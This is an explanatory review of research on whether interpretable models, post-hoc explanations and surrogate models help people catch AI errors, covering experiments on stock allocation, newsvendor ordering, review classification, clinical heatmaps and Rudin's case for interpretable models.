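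Still, these experiments are unusually good evidence about transparency itself, because the team registered its main hypotheses in advance, used large groups and kept the predictions the same whether or not people could see the model's coefficients. Seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes in three experiments and made no clear difference in the fourth.

### Stock recommendations at a fashion company

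The apartment experiments show how lay people handle a model's errors in an unfamiliar task. Employees who know their business may make quite different use of information about how a model works. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied staff at a large fashion company who decide how many of each product to send to each store. The company is Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, according to Brown's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

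For half of the decisions, staff got recommendations from a simple model, a weighted average of a product's sales over the previous three weeks. For the other half, they got them from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. Staff could work out how the simple model calculated a recommendation, but not how the machine-learning model did.

Staff accepted more of the complex model's recommendations than the simple one's, and they performed better with it. According to Brown, the same was true where the two models were about equally good. When staff overruled the simple model in those cases, stores ran out of stock more often, sold less and earned less revenue.

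To find out why, the researchers carried out 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten stock allocators, two managers and two developers. When the simple model recommended something unexpected, the allocators tried to work out what had gone wrong. They made up stories linking the sales figures to the recommendation, then overruled it because of those stories. DeStefano and colleagues call this **overconfident troubleshooting**: people reject an interpretable model's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand the process behind it.

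Suppose a store sold 12 handbags last week, 8 the week before and 4 the week before that, and the model gives these weeks weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It forecasts

0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 9.2 handbags.

Suppose the simple model recommends sending a store nine units, and the allocator expected about six. She can see that last week's sales of 12 raised the forecast. She remembers that a tour group visited the store, decides that the 12 was a fluke, and sends six. She may be right, but sales may have risen for a reason she hasn't thought of, and she probably wouldn't have looked for a fluke if the forecast had agreed with her. The complex model might also recommend nine, but it would give her no single figure to dispute.

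The interviews suggest another reason staff accepted the complex model. They knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it, which reassured them when they were unsure. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm". They attribute the higher acceptance to this involvement combined with the fact that staff could not interrogate the model.

The field experiment is a weaker test of transparency than the apartment experiments because its two models also differed in the data they used and in who had helped to build them. Staff might also have had a good reason to distrust the simple model, since an average of three weeks' sales can't account for an upcoming holiday. A cleaner test would have given half the staff the complex model's recommendations under the simple model's name. But unlike participants in the apartment experiments, the staff at Tapestry were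 doing their real jobs, and their overrides had real consequences.

### Explaining an order for bread

A laboratory experiment on a similar problem removes some of these doubts, because everyone had the same model. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) asked 609 people to run an imaginary bread shop. Each day, participants decided how many loaves to order before knowing how many they could sell.

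This is a version of the newsvendor problem, which has a well-known solution that can look wrong on most days. Suppose a loaf costs $2 and sells for $5, and the shop throws away what it doesn't sell. One more loaf earns $3 if a customer wants it and loses $2 otherwise. The shop should keep adding loaves until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

3 × (1 − *F*) = 2 × *F*, so *F* = 0.6,

where *F* is the chance that demand is no higher than the order. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 950 loaves, the best order is 50 + 0.6 × 900 = 590. On about 60% of days the shop will have bread left over. Someone who judges the order by that day's sales will think that it was too high most of the time, though no other fixed order would earn more on average.

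In the experiment, participants didn't know the range of demand. For 30 rounds, most of them first chose an order, then saw the model's recommendation, and either kept their own number or took the model's. The groups differed in what else they saw:

| Information about the model | Share of rounds in which people took its order |
|---|---|
| A general description | 45.2% |
| The reasoning behind its design | 46.5% |
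| How it calculates each order, step by step | 39.9% |
| Both the reasoning and the steps | 35.7% |
| Its total profit next to the participant's own | 48.2% |

People who saw both the reasoning and the steps used the model significantly less than those who saw only a general description. People who saw only the steps also used it less, but that difference could be due to chance. Knowing why the designers built the model as they did made little difference.

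Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the model did, and on average people could have earned about 10% more by always taking its advice. In their comments, participants suggested that seeing the steps had made them feel able to work out the order themselves. Altintas and colleagues infer that this led to "computational overconfidence", the belief that they could beat the model. This is close to what the interviews at Tapestry revealed, but the experiment did not measure overconfidence directly.

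### Formulas that look too simple

Experts may also reject a transparent model because it seems too simple for the job, even if they find no fault in its calculations. In *Keep It Mystic?*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues gave people forecasting advice from a simple but optimal algorithm, and told only some of them how it worked. Those who were told understood the algorithm better, but they valued its advice less, used it less and made worse forecasts.

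In a follow-up, *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) varied the algorithm's complexity and how much people knew about it, while keeping the advice identical. People's use of the advice depended on whether they thought the algorithm's complexity suited the task. When they learned how it worked and thought it too simple, they used its advice much less, but when they thought it too complex, they used the advice about as much as when its complexity seemed right. The researchers compare this pattern to a plateau, because use of the advice rises until the algorithm seems complex enough and then levels off.

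People may distrust a simple rule because they can see how simple it is, which is a problem for anyone who recommends simple rules on the grounds that people will accept them. A bail score with two inputs predicted missed court dates about as well as a random forest with 64, but a judge who reads the score may think that a defendant's future can't depend on two facts. How simple the rule seems to her is a poor guide to its accuracy. Dawes's equal-weight models would look even cruder to her, yet they often predicted better than experts did.

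Telling people how accurate the simple rule is might help, because they would no longer have to judge it by its appearance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' model used two facts about each apartment and left out six others that participants could see. They similarly suggest that participants might have trusted the model more if they had known that adding those six facts would not make it more accurate.

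### Missed errors and imagined errors

Transparency can therefore harm oversight by making people miss errors, as it did with the apartments, or see errors that aren't there, as it did with the handbags and the bread. Both mistakes lower the override ratio, but they aren't equally harmful.

Take the judge from the earlier example, with a model that is right 90% of the time, and suppose that seeing its workings changes one of her two override rates:

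| | Overrides of right outputs | Overrides of wrong outputs | Override ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workings hidden | 5% | 30% | 6 | 88.5% |
| She misses more errors | 5% | 20% | 4 | 87.5% |
| She imagines more errors | 10% | 30% | 3 | 84.0% |

Mistaken overrides do more harm here than missed errors. Her behaviour changes half as much when the model is right as when it is wrong, but the model is right far more often. Missed errors can do more harm overall if each one is much worse than a mistaken override, as may be the case when a scan shows a tumour.

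People may use a model's workings to support what they already think, which could explain why the same kind of information makes some people too trusting and others too critical. Altintas and colleagues report that managers in the fashion study used what they knew about the simple model to confirm their prior opinions. An allocator with a firm view would find a reason to reject a recommendation that conflicts with it, while a lay person with no idea what an apartment should cost would find a reason to accept the model's price.

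The third apartment experiment only partly fits this idea. People formed their own view before they saw the model, and seeing its coefficients no longer made them too trusting. But it didn't make them reject good predictions either, whereas seeing how the bread model worked seems to have done so. The choices people were given may partly explain the difference, because participants in the bread experiment had to choose between their own number and the model's, while those in the apartment experiment could compromise. Nobody seems to have tested the idea directly by varying how strong people's opinions are before they see how a model works.

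### More favourable results

Some studies find that people accept a model more when they can see how it works, but this doesn't show that they catch more of its mistakes. Altintas and colleagues cite examples from clinical diagnosis and from detecting deception. In the bike-rental experiment by Bohlen's team, people also accepted the transparent model more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

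*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) comes closer to showing that. Participants checked claims made up of several smaller facts, with help from an AI system that worked through the facts one at a time. A control group saw only the system's advice, and a second group also learned how the system worked in general. Two more groups followed the system's steps in order, read the documents it had retrieved, and then compared its intermediate answers with their own. Working step by step improved decisions in some situations, including when the system's advice was misleading, and it helped most for people who paid attention to the intermediate answers.

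This result is encouraging, but the people who worked step by step also read the evidence and answered each part of the question themselves, so the extra effort may have helped more than the transparency. As in the third apartment experiment, visible workings seem less risky when people have already studied the case.

A readable model can also help people who are looking for flaws in the model rather than judging individual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the coefficients, noticed that the model would add $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment, and designed their odd apartments to expose the problem. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Half of the participants who were given a model could see the same coefficients, but they were asked to estimate prices, not to look for flaws in the formula.

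## Whether explanations of complex models help people catch errors

Developers who want to keep a model too complex to read often explain each of its recommendations separately. They hope people will notice that a recommendation is wrong when the reason given for it is bad.

A loan officer whose system recommends rejecting an applicant might see any of these post-hoc explanations:

| Form | What the loan officer sees |
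|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs | The application, with the lines on missed payments and income shaded |
| Feature weights | A chart: missed payments −0.4, income −0.1, savings +0.2 |
| Similar examples | Four past applicants whom the model treats as alike, and what happened to their loans |
| Rule | With two or more missed payments, the model almost always recommends rejection |
| Counterfactual | With one missed payment instead of two, the model would have recommended approval |

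Programs often compute highlights and weights by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. LIME, a widely used method, removes words from a text and estimates how much each one contributed to the model's answer.

Some bad reasons are easy to spot. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI's reasons for judging their fat content. One plate held apples and beets, but the ingredients listed beneath it were avocado and bacon, so anyone who compared the two would know not to rely on the AI for that plate.

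For explanations to help people catch errors in general, the reasons given have to look worse when the model's answer is wrong than when it is right. People also have to read the reasons and know enough about the subject to see what is wrong with them. An experiment can test whether explanations help people catch errors only if some of the model's recommendations are wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but every recommendation in the study was correct, so a participant who accepted them all would have had a perfect score.

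### Reviews, exam questions and defendants

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with earlier studies that had found benefits from explanations. In almost all of them, the AI alone did better than people did with its help. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, but the AI was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would probably have raised their accuracy.

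Bansal's team therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 questions from a preparation book for the American law-school entrance exam. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that supported the AI's answer. For exam questions, it was a short argument prepared by one of the researchers.

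People who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score were 89% accurate on beer reviews, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. People who also saw highlights were 88% accurate, and explanations made no significant difference in any of the three tasks.

This average combines two opposite effects. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate when it was wrong on the beer reviews and exam questions. When it was wrong on the book reviews, explanations made people about 5% more accurate. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that such obvious mistakes taught people to rely on the AI less. The AI made only eight mistakes in each set of reviews and seven on the exam questions, so these comparisons rest on few cases.

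Highlights can mislead people even when they describe the model accurately. A review that the AI wrongly classifies as positive usually contains some praise, and the highlights mark that praise. A reader who sees it may agree with the AI and never reach the complaint at the end. To counter this, the researchers tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. It also did not improve when a person chose the highlights, so poor highlighting by the program can't fully explain the result.

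The confidence score may have left little for explanations to add. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, so the score was already a good guide to which reviews needed more care.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also found no clear benefit from explanations. They asked 300 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend or whether strangers had high incomes. One group had no AI help, a second saw an AI's predictions, and a third saw both the predictions and a rule naming the facts that were enough to produce each one. Seeing the predictions made people more accurate about income but not about reoffending. Adding the rules did not significantly improve accuracy on either task.

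People in this experiment followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but explanations did not significantly change how well they told the difference. Only 14 of the 200 people with an AI were more accurate than it was, and ten of those had seen no explanations. With 50 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a small benefit. On the income task, people with explanations did much better than people with no AI. Without the group that saw only predictions, the researchers could easily have attributed that improvement to the explanations.

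### When both override rates fall

Explanations that make people accept more recommendations of every kind lower both *p*, the share of right outputs they override, and *q*, the share of wrong ones. Suppose an explanation leaves a person making a fraction *c* of her usual overrides, whether the model is right or wrong. Her override ratio does not change, because *cq*/*cp* = *q*/*p*. Her accuracy becomes

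*a* + *c*[(1 − *a*)*q* − *ap*],

where *a* is the model's own accuracy and the part in square brackets is what her usual overrides add or take away. As *c* shrinks, her accuracy approaches *a*, which is what the model would achieve with nobody checking it.

Take the bail judge who overrides 5% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and suppose that explanations halve both rates:

| | Share of errors she catches | Accuracy with a 90% model | Accuracy with a 60% model |
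|---|---|---|---|
| Usual overrides | 30% | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| Half as many | 15% | 89.3% | 64.5% |
| None | 0% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

With the better model, accuracy rises even though she catches half as many errors, and it would rise further if an explanation led her to stop checking altogether. With the weaker model, her overrides had improved accuracy, so the same change in behaviour lowers it.

Real explanations can do worse than this. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answers. Some saw only the advice. Others could also see five kinds of explanation, including feature weights and counterfactuals, either on a dashboard or in a chat window where they chose questions to bring them up.

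| | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Held firm when they were right and the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chat | 60% | 23% | 67% |

Final accuracy covers all cases, but the other figures cover only those in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. In these disagreements, the dashboard lowered *p* from 65% to 50% and *q* from 57% to 29%, so the override ratio fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6. The drop in *q* was statistically significant for both kinds of explanation, but the drop in *p* was significant only for the chat. The differences in final accuracy could be due to chance. In another version, where a language model ran the chat, people resisted wrong advice only 11% of the time.

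He and colleagues suspect that people had an "illusion of explanatory depth", the feeling of understanding something better than one does. The staff who overruled a simple stock model also seemed to overestimate their understanding, but in their case it led them to reject good advice. In the loan experiment, people may have thought the AI was more competent because it could answer so many questions about itself.

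### People who barely read the reasons

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction inside one explanation to check whether participants were reading. Participants were predicting which university students would drop out, and the hidden text asked them to go against the AI's suggestion. About 87% missed it, although all had passed an ordinary attention check.

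The test was harsher than it sounds, because the case was easy and the AI agreed with the answer everyone had already given. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. That is a sensible way to save effort, but someone who has made the same mistake as the AI is unlikely to study the explanation that might reveal it.

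In one study, when the AI disagreed with them, the 283 participants switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. The explanation's format had a large influence on switching. Some participants saw no explanation, and the rest saw the same kind of information about which facts mattered most, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. Among people with no experience of AI, the text raised the odds of switching more than sixfold compared with no explanation, and the bar chart raised them almost fivefold. Highlighting had no significant effect.

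The text persuaded these inexperienced participants to switch almost as often when the AI was wrong (73% of cases) as when it was right (77%). People who had used AI before switched in 37% of cases when it was wrong and 51% when it was right. Spillner and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and some of the groups are small. People took about four times as long over their final decision with the text as with no explanation, so spending more time with an explanation does not guarantee that people read it more critically.

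### Heatmaps outside the lungs

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians can use such explanations to catch a badly flawed model.

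In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each judged two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model.

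| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. Heatmaps reduced the accuracy loss from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point gain would have reversed less than two-thirds of the loss.

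Some of the biased model's heatmaps gave a clue to the bias by highlighting bones instead of lungs, since bone density reveals age. But a heatmap shows only which areas of the image the model used, not what information it drew from them. To conclude from a bright patch on the spine that the model was relying on the patient's age, a clinician would have to know that models use such shortcuts and think of this one. The clinicians had only three biased cases each. Someone who looked through hundreds of these heatmaps might well have noticed the pattern, but that person would more likely be a developer than a doctor treating patients.

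Heatmaps seem to add little for specialists too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and some of it may reflect practice because the conditions came in that order. The review rated only about one in six of its studies as having a low risk of bias.

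### What 106 experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

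| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI clearly helped people. But on average there was no **human-AI synergy**, and the person or the AI, whichever was stronger, would usually have done better alone than the two did together.

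Explanations did not significantly change either result, and neither did showing the AI's confidence. This does not prove that explanations have no effect, because the experiments varied greatly and an average over many kinds of explanation can obscure a few that help. Most of the results also concern overall performance, which may barely change if an explanation makes people accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

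The factor that mattered most was whether the person or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with one team's experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. The AI was right in 73% of cases, and people who saw its answers were right in 90%. Even if they kept all of its right answers, the other 17 points had to come from the 27% of cases it got wrong. With the hotel reviews, people changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

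Vaccaro's team suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. The example supports this, because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so a higher standard for overrides can't explain the difference. In general, though, that standard rises as the AI improves. Both reasons suggest that people will find it harder to add anything as models improve, unless they know something the models don't.

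Most of these results come from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In those tasks, *g* for synergy was −0.27. In the far fewer tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, *g* was +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero but was significantly higher than in the decision tasks.

### How much an explanation could help

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to work out in advance where explanations could help. It starts with an ideal user, who draws every correct conclusion from the information she has. If she already has the model's inputs and output, she learns nothing new from an explanation, because a program calculates it from them.

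Real people miss things, and an explanation can help by drawing their attention to them. The possible gain therefore depends on how much useful information people have overlooked. Let *R* be the ideal user's expected score with a given set of information. Then Guo and colleagues define

- the **theoretic value** as *R*(inputs) − *R*(no information about the case);
- the **human-complementary value** as *R*(inputs) − *R*(people's decisions without the explanation);
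- the **behavioural value** as the score people actually get with the explanation, minus their score without it.

Suppose half of 100 hotel reviews are fake, and an ideal user would judge 80 correctly if she could read them. She would get 50 right knowing only that half are fake, so the theoretic value is 30 reviews. If she could get 75 right just by knowing how ordinary readers had judged each review, those readers have already extracted most of the useful information in the text, and the human-complementary value is only five reviews. If she would get only 55 right from their judgments, the human-complementary value is 25, and an explanation could help her much more.

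The researchers applied these measures to an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews and to the beer and book reviews that Bansal's team used. People are bad at spotting fake reviews, so explanations could help a lot. Highlighting words raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and showing similar examples raised it by 8. Most people can tell whether a beer review is positive, so the explanations added almost no information to their own judgments. The measured effects on beer and book reviews ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one. Guo's team say their method would have predicted this before anyone ran the study.

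This is a good argument for explanations in tasks that people find hard. But the fake-review experiment also had a group that saw words highlighted at random, and their accuracy rose by 7 points. The 95% confidence interval was 3 to 10 points for random highlights and 7 to 13 for real ones, so the two overlap. Random highlights could show people what they had overlooked only by luck. More likely, they made the AI's answers look justified, so people trusted them more. The AI was right 87% of the time and people alone were barely better than chance, so trusting it more would raise their accuracy whatever the reason for the trust.

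People made better decisions, which is a real gain if that is the only goal. But they could have gained more by copying the AI, so the improvement is little evidence that explanations helped them catch its errors.

The framework also bears on a dispute about when explanations are useful. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have argued that explanations help people make decisions only when they let people verify the answer, as a worked solution to a maze would. Guo's team disagree. Telling a doctor that a model is often wrong about patients over 80 doesn't let her verify its answer for a particular patient, but it could lead her to rely more on her own examination, which may reveal something the model missed.

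### Trust ratings and guesses about the AI

Many researchers evaluate explanations by asking people how much they trust the AI, which explanation they prefer, or what they think the AI will answer, without measuring people's decisions. Buçinca's team tested whether these measures predict how well people decide. They compared two kinds of explanation for the AI's judgments about how much fat a meal contained: photographs of four similar meals, and a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognized. The AI judged 75% of the meals correctly.

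In one experiment, 183 people guessed the AI's answers. In another, 102 people judged the fat content for themselves, 65 of whom had the AI's recommendations and explanations.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Trusted more by people guessing its answer | 58% | 42% |
| Trusted more by people making decisions | 35% | 65% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
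| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who guessed the AI's answers did equally well whether the explanation showed similar meals or an ingredient list, so that test did not reveal that one was much better for catching errors. The guessers trusted the similar meals more, but people who made real decisions trusted the ingredient list more, even though it left them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

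The override rates *p* and *q* were 22% and 63% with the similar meals, and 19% and 48% with the ingredient list. The ratios are about 2.9 and 2.5, both below the 3 needed when the model is 75% accurate. Overall, explanations raised accuracy from 68% with recommendations alone to 74%. The published results don't include how people without explanations did when the AI was wrong, so we can't tell whether the similar meals helped people catch errors or just hurt their ability to do so less than the list did.

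Guessing a model's answer well requires knowing how the model behaves, but catching its mistakes about food requires knowing something about food that the model got wrong. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing a short formula improved people's guesses about its predictions but usually made them worse at correcting its worst mistakes.

Preferences also depend on how researchers ask about them. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people talk through their decisions aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, the reverse of the preference among people who decided silently. The researchers think that talking made people analyse the explanations more carefully. People can also value an explanation that doesn't help them. On the law-school questions, 63% of those who saw the adaptive written explanations rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence,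 but the two groups were about equally accurate.

Explanations that people find harder to understand may be more useful. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on loan applications with no AI, an AI alone, or an AI with one of four kinds of explanation. Feature weights did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature weights. But in an unplanned analysis, counterfactuals seemed to raise accuracy when the AI was wrong and make little difference when it was right. That would mean people caught more errors, a higher *q* without a higher *p*. However, each person made only eight decisions and this was one of many comparisons, so the result needs to be tested in a new experiment designed for that purpose.

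## Simple stand-in models and what they can and cannot reveal

An explanation of one recommendation tells a loan officer little about how the model treats other applicants. To show people how a complex model behaves in general, a developer can fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates it. This takes three steps:

1. Run the complex model on many cases and record its outputs.
2. Fit a small decision tree, a short list of rules or a linear formula to those outputs, not to what actually happened.
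3. Run both models on new cases and measure how closely they agree.

This agreement is the surrogate's **fidelity**. For yes-or-no outputs, it is the share of cases where the two models give the same answer. For numerical outputs, researchers often use R², the share of the variation in the complex model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

In 1995, Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from neural networks with a method called TREPAN, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists among the early examples. Extracting a tree now takes a few lines of code. An example in *ReasonX* (2026) trains a neural network, collects its predictions, and fits them with a decision tree that applies at most three tests to each case.

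A tree that small is easy to read but can leave out a lot. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that one surrogate for a whole model may hide differences in how the model treats different groups. Suppose a loan model gives income a lot of weight for applicants under 30 and no weight for everyone else. A linear surrogate may give income a moderate weight for everybody, which is wrong for both groups. Fidelity can also be high for a trivial reason. If the model approves 93% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has 93% fidelity.

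LIME fits a new surrogate around each case instead. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe in *Why Should I Trust You?*, it makes many copies of a text with random words missing and runs the complex model on each copy. It then fits a linear formula that uses only a few of the words, with the weights that minimize

Σ π(*z*) · [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²,

where *z* is an altered copy, *f*(*z*) is the complex model's output for it, *g*(*z*) is the surrogate's output, and π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original. The result is a short list of words and weights that applies only to texts much like this one. Because the copies are random, a second run can produce different weights. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) therefore measures a local surrogate's stability as well as its fidelity.

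### Seventy disagreements

Suppose a complex model gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right, and a surrogate agrees with it on 930 of them:

| | Surrogate agrees | Surrogate differs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex model right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Complex model wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The surrogate reproduces 80 of the complex model's 100 errors. In those 80 cases, a person who consults the surrogate sees a wrong answer and a simple reason for it, such as "two missed payments, so reject".

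The complex model is wrong in 29% of the 70 disagreements, compared with 10% of all cases, so a disagreement can warn of an error. But a person who overrides the complex model at every disagreement has in effect replaced it with the surrogate. She corrects 20 errors and introduces 50, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%.

The model is wrong in 20 of the flagged cases and right in 50, so reviewing only those cases improves accuracy only if her override ratio is above 2.5. The bail judge from earlier has a ratio of six, which is too low for reviewing all the cases but high enough here. She would correct six of the 20 errors and wrongly override two or three of the 50 right answers, raising accuracy slightly, to just over 90%.

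This may overestimate her, since cases that two models disagree on may also be hard for people. Even if she judged every flagged case correctly, she would still miss the 80 errors that the models share.

Higher fidelity makes a surrogate a better description of the model but leaves fewer disagreements to check. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would flag no cases and reproduce all 100 of the model's errors. A second opinion is more useful if its errors fall on different cases, but a surrogate is built to give the same answers as the model, including the wrong ones.

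High fidelity also doesn't mean that the surrogate predicts well. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate matched the network's predictions closely, with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network's R² was 0.87 and the surrogate's was only 0.67, lower than the 0.78 of an ordinary linear formula fitted directly to the costs.

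That gap is probably so large because of a flaw in this particular network. On any one set of cases, the best linear surrogate does worse than the ordinary formula only to the extent that the network's errors follow a linear pattern. Here that pattern would have to account for most of the network's error, and better training should have removed the pattern.

### Rudin's case for using the simple model itself

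*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people who need a simple model to understand a complex one could just use the simple model. A stand-in that matched the complex model perfectly would make the complex model unnecessary. Any other stand-in is wrong about the complex model in some cases, and a user who doesn't know which cases can't fully trust either model.

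People can partly address this by running both models and checking where their answers differ. Rudin's other objection, that a surrogate can reach the same outputs from different inputs, is harder to answer because it applies even where the answers agree. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict rearrest. Race mattered in the linear model, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through those correlations. A surrogate can also agree well with a model but fail to reveal an objectionable input that the model uses.

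With a transparent model, nobody has to check whether an explanation matches it. *Position* (2026), which includes a survey of researchers and practitioners, found that people who used only interpretable models did not face this problem.

Rudin also thinks people are more likely to make mistakes when they use complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If staff have a 1% chance of mistyping each one, independently of the others, about 73% of defendants will have at least one wrong entry (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A judge may also not know that COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, but she could see this if the model were transparent. Transparency might not be enough, since the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city could read their points score and still seem to have counted probation twice.

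Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any random forest can be turned into a perfect surrogate, a single decision tree that gives identical outputs, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. By Rudin's argument, people should then use the tree instead of the forest, but even the smallest identical tree may be too large to read.

Rudin proposes a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

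### Accuracy, images and language

How much that law would change depends on how often simple models are as accurate as complex ones. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful columns such as age and number of arrests. Many quite different models often fit such data about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS.

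Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used 442,067 Americans' answers to a health survey to test how well ten models could identify people who had ever had a heart attack. In the main comparison, the models' AUCs ranged only from 84.0% to 84.4%. An additive model, which people can read one curve at a time, reached 84.3%.

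But this model had 37 inputs as well as terms for pairs of inputs. An analyst can study a model like that in an afternoon, but a doctor can't work through it during an appointment. The five-input rules that Jung and colleagues tested were less accurate than random forests, so people who need a simpler model may have to give up some accuracy.

*Learning Performance Maximizing Ensembles with Explainability Guarantees* (Pisztora and Li, 2024) proposes a method that sends a case to a readable model when that model is likely to do well enough, and to a black box otherwise. Across 31 data sets, the readable model could handle 74% of cases on average without lowering the combined system's performance. The black box still handles the other quarter, which may be the cases where people most need help.

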